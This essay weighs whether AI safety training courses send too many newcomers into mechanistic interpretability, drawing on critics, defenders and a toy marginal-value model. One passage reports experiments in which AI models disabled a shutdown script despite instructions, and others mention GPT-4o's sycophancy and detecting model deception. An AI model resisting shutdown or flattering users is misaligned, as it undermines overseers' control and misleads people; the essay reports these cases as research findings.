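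His main reason was that he expected other methods to beat interpretability at almost everything people wanted it for. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, its researchers would be far more likely to have found it by prompting the model than by interpretability alone. On this view, each year a talented person spent tracing circuits could have gone to dangerous-capability tests, technical work on regulation or public demonstrations of the risks.

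The loss is smaller if the person would never have done those things, as Nanda thought was true of many interpretability researchers. Wiblin, summarising their interview, added that the field still needs people because AI safety as a whole gets far too little investment for its importance. This is a good reason to welcome newcomers, but a weak reason to ignore which research areas they choose.

Final projects are also a poor measure of lost talent. The organiser of ARENA's June 2023 run objected that the projects were mainly meant to give students engineering skills and experience of working in a group. Many students had gravitated towards interpretability because they spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it. By the end of the course, students' opinions of mechanistic interpretability had risen in some cases and fallen in others, while their opinion of technical safety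 research as a whole had improved more consistently. Students who leave with a better opinion of safety research can still go into another area of it.

Charbel-Raphaël also worried about people who tried hard to get into the popular interpretability streams at MATS, failed, and lost motivation, though he gave no figures. Popular programmes, including ARENA, reject most applicants whatever their subject. Spreading applicants more evenly would help only where other mentors had room. One MATS mentor, for example, accepted nobody in summer 2023. If that mentor worked outside interpretability, someone who narrowly missed an interpretability place might have got in by preparing for that mentor's subject instead.

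### What Charbel-Raphaël took back

Around the end of 2024, he reviewed his essay claim by claim and roughly estimated the probability that each was right. He now thought interpretability was more feasible. Sparse autoencoders had worked much better than he expected, and he had been too quick to dismiss methods that control a model by changing its activations. He had also argued that the world was too poorly coordinated for researchers to publish interpretability work safely, and he now gave that less than a 10% chance of being right. He conceded that he had undervalued the indirect benefits of understanding models.

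He also softened his claim about deception. In 2023 he had written that detecting it with interpretability was out of reach. He now said only that detecting it without interpretability was much simpler.

But he kept his view of where newcomers should go. He was very happy that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good had diversified, and he thought the alternatives he had recommended had since done more for safety than interpretability had. He was judging his own advice, and someone with different views about what reduces risk would judge it differently. Still, a supporter of the field came close to agreeing with him in August 2025, writing in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he could not yet point to a success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without analysing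 circuits.

Charbel-Raphaël still uses interpretability to draw students in. He schedules it early in his own seminar because even a rough introduction engages them more than a carefully prepared session on risks and solutions. So his objection is to how many people stay in the subject, not to its appeal.

### Benefits that nobody can name in advance

Richard Ngo used the example of electricity to argue that nobody can predict what a young science will be used for. The Stanford essay makes a similar point. Its author had seen neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning go from unfashionable to central, and he feared the damage he could do by steering people away from a subject that later proved important. These examples are a biased sample, though, because people rarely tell stories about obscure fields that stayed useless.

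In his reply to Charbel-Raphaël, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described interpretability as a bet on creating new tools that other safety methods could use. In a debate between AI systems, for example, each might be able to criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah thought it would be very hard to predict which tools would become possible.

However, Shah had already become less excited about projects that work out by hand how a model does a simple algorithmic task, because they reused well-tested techniques without extending them. Many beginners did projects of this kind. The argument from unforeseeable benefits therefore supports research at the limits of the methods more strongly than it supports finding another circuit in GPT-2 Small.

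Researchers also disagree about how much understanding is enough to be useful. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2023 that detailed, bottom-up interpretability would probably have to achieve very ambitious goals to be worth much. He estimated that a full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. If he is right, a newcomer's explanation of one small behaviour has little value unless the larger effort succeeds. Nanda holds that partial understanding already helps with testing and monitoring, in which case small contributions can be useful by themselves.

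Defenders of interpretability research have mostly not argued that so many people should work on it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Charbel-Raphaël, argues only that some fundamental interpretability research is needed. It doesn't argue that interpretability matters more than other areas, and it allows that the community may have overinvested in certain forms of it.

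### A bubble, and deference to famous researchers

Concentration can also change how people judge their own work. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) described six months of trying to make progress in the field. Tan built a tool for visualising circuits at a hackathon, joined Nanda's training phase at MATS, and looked for the circuits that make a small Gemma model refuse requests, but found little of interest. Tan blamed poor access to mentors and collaborators, weak self-management, mediocre research taste and, most of all, a lack of enthusiasm for the methods.

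In a comment below the essay, Tan wrote that "the mech interp bubble is real" and that researchers drifted towards increasingly esoteric problems, which made sense within the field but had little to do with important problems outside it. When something new happened in AI, they thought first about what it meant for interpretability. Tan guessed that anyone studying sparse autoencoders outside a large company was probably producing work that only other interpretability researchers would read, though it might still be valuable.

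One person's experience can't show how common this was. Specialists in any subject talk mostly to each other, and a technical field needs some of that to check its results. But the risk is greater for beginners who have studied nothing else, because they have nothing to compare the work with. Tan's remedy was to talk to people who don't work on interpretability, which a course could arrange fairly easily.

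Another critic, commenting on Google DeepMind's change of direction, blamed the safety community's habit of worshipping geniuses, gave Chris Olah as the example, and called the disappointing outcome entirely foreseeable. The critic was almost certainly the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, because the commenter mentioned having excluded interpretability from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a paper Hendrycks led. Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had already criticised the field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, although they called the wish to understand AI systems an understandable impulse.

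Prominent people influenced others, including Nanda and Redwood, but it's harder to show that people followed them blindly. Redwood's leaders had begun to doubt the field within about a year, after testing its explanations themselves. Deference can also help correct a concentration, since students who follow Nanda will have heard him lower his hopes. And a few researchers may be much better than others at finding promising directions, in which case following them is sensible.

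### Do the skills transfer?

Crowding in interpretability is a much smaller problem if people who learn it can easily move to other safety work. Google DeepMind reports that its interpretability researchers' skills transferred well. One of its examples, which involves almost no interpretability in the usual sense, concerns an experiment where an AI model had to solve a series of maths problems and learned that it would shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

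The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, without looking at any activations, and found that the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. They tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model complied every time. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted. A student doing activation patching uses the same method of forming an explanation, changing one thing and checking whether the prediction holds.

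This is good evidence that interpretability researchers can do such work, but weaker evidence that interpretability taught them how. Google DeepMind says the scientific mindset is not unique to the field, and suspects that safety researchers who like empirical science were more likely to go into interpretability. Its researchers are also far more experienced than someone leaving a bootcamp.

Tan was less favourable. Working on interpretability had taught a hacker's mindset, a wariness of fooling oneself and the habit of getting to a first graph quickly, but little about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing code for large experiments. Someone who moved into evaluations or reinforcement learning would need those skills. ARENA's students spend a week on each of those two subjects, so the gap may be narrower for them than for people who learn interpretability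 alone.

Some people, such as Cody Rushing, have made the move. Tan went to work with Owain Evans, who studies models mainly through their behaviour, and co-wrote the February 2025 paper on emergent misalignment. Charbel-Raphaël co-founded a French centre for AI safety and is very confident that this reduces risk much more than his earlier work did. We can't tell from these cases whether each person would have done better by starting in the second area. A fair test would compare them with similar people who started there, but nobody seems to have tried this.

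### When one more person should join

A simple model shows how a field can be valuable as a whole and still be a poor choice for the next person. Suppose that the first researchers in an area take the most promising problems, so each new person adds less than the one before. One formula with this property is

total value = 10 × √(number of researchers)

Suppose also that interpretability and evaluations are equally important, but that interpretability has four times as many people. All the numbers are invented:

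| | Interpretability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers now | 144 | 36 |
| Total value now | 120 | 60 |
| Value added by one more average researcher | 0.42 | 0.83 |

Interpretability produces twice as much in total as evaluations, but one more average researcher adds only half as much to interpretability as to evaluations. A newcomer who would be average in both areas should therefore choose evaluations.

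Personal fit can reverse this. Suppose a newcomer would be average in evaluations but do the work of three people in interpretability. Joining the crowded area would then add

10 × (√147 − √144) ≈ 1.24

which is more than 0.83. If the newcomer were worth only one and a half average interpretability researchers, the figure would be 0.62, and evaluations would still be better. The break-even point is about two. Wiblin's summary gives fit as another reason the field still needs people, since some are much better suited to it than to other research.

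The answer also depends on what newcomers and their mentors would otherwise have done. If someone would otherwise leave AI safety, a contribution of 0.42 is better than none. But if training that person took up mentoring time worth 0.5, the field would end up slightly worse off. And if work in interpretability were twice as important as work in evaluations, an average newcomer would add about the same in either. The square root is a guess too. In a very young field, extra people may make everyone more productive by checking each other's results and building tools such as TransformerLens, which helped beginners.

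Newcomers rarely know which research areas suit them. Someone who has done only interpretability exercises has tested their fit in one area, and may mistake enjoyment for unusual ability. Tan needed six months to assess personal fit. Trying several areas for a week each takes less time but gives a much rougher answer.

### The worry about leaving too early

By late 2025, some researchers worried instead that the turn to practical results would lead people to abandon fundamental understanding too soon. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compared practical methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. The fix may later fail without warning. Since future AI systems will probably differ from today's, he wanted knowledge that would still apply to them, or at least let people know before a method stopped working.

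Gao also thought ambitious work was progressing. The *Bob* and *Alice* circuit involves about 1,660 channels, 64 in each of its attention heads. Gao's team had since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledged that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new models to be easier to understand instead of explaining an existing one. He said that every current technique scored zero on the strictest tests researchers could devise. This creates a bad incentive, because a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an older, looser one.

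One researcher who replied to Google DeepMind feared that newcomers would give up on deep scientific understanding before learning what they were giving up. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around benefits they expected within ten years. Another participant answered that the great majority of the world's progress comes from small improvements.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes a different danger. Under the practical approach, researchers who study a model's internals compete with people who skip that extra work and only try to improve a score. A project that taught researchers something about the model but scored lower would be dropped. The author would prefer people to commit openly either to understanding models or to improving the score.

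Google DeepMind team members accept part of this criticism. They disagree about how much curiosity-driven research there should be, but agree that some of the field should do it. They expect it to attract too many people anyway because researchers find it so appealing, so they want the next person to lean towards practical work. They found it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering was really overcrowded.

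There is little sign yet that newcomers are leaving interpretability too early. Students in both 2026 ARENA cohorts still voted it their favourite subject. But the votes don't show what kind of interpretability they wanted to do, so a student could move entirely to probes and steering vectors without appearing to leave the field.

### What course designers could do

Courses could offer exercises on other subjects that are as polished as those on interpretability. This would let students test their fit more fairly, but the people best able to write such exercises are active researchers, who would have to give up research time. The material also dates quickly. ARENA, for example, rebuilt its agent exercises about a year after it first taught evaluations. Too much polish could also hide the hard part of evaluations, which is deciding what to measure. As a compromise, courses could give students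 a flawed evaluation and ask them to find the mistake, an exercise that has a checkable answer but still requires judgment.

Organisers could also separate projects from what students have just learned. A gap of a few weeks would give students time to consider other subjects, but they would lose their partners and teaching assistants, and some could not afford to wait. Changing the order of chapters is easier but probably not enough. In 2023, most projects were on interpretability even though two other chapters came between the interpretability chapter and the projects. If students were influenced mainly by the people around them, a better method would be to have every student draft two proposals in different areas and discuss each with a researcher from that area. That would require mentors from several fields and could take a day out of a project week that is already too short for many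 students.

Finally, courses could teach students how to choose a problem. Besides its advice on proxy tasks, Google DeepMind's team suggests reconsidering a project after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. It often recommends that early-stage researchers pick a provisional task, explore for a few days and revise the task. It also wants a stronger justification for projects on toy models and GPT-2 Small, which most beginners learn on.

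Students would need to hear the objections too. One reader whom Charbel-Raphaël did not dissuade from interpretability still thought everyone choosing between it and other areas should read his essay. A course could assign it with Gao's. Discussing them would take time from programming in an already crowded course. It would also give teachers more influence over students' careers, and a teacher who presented the practical approach as settled could discourage the few students best suited to fundamental research.
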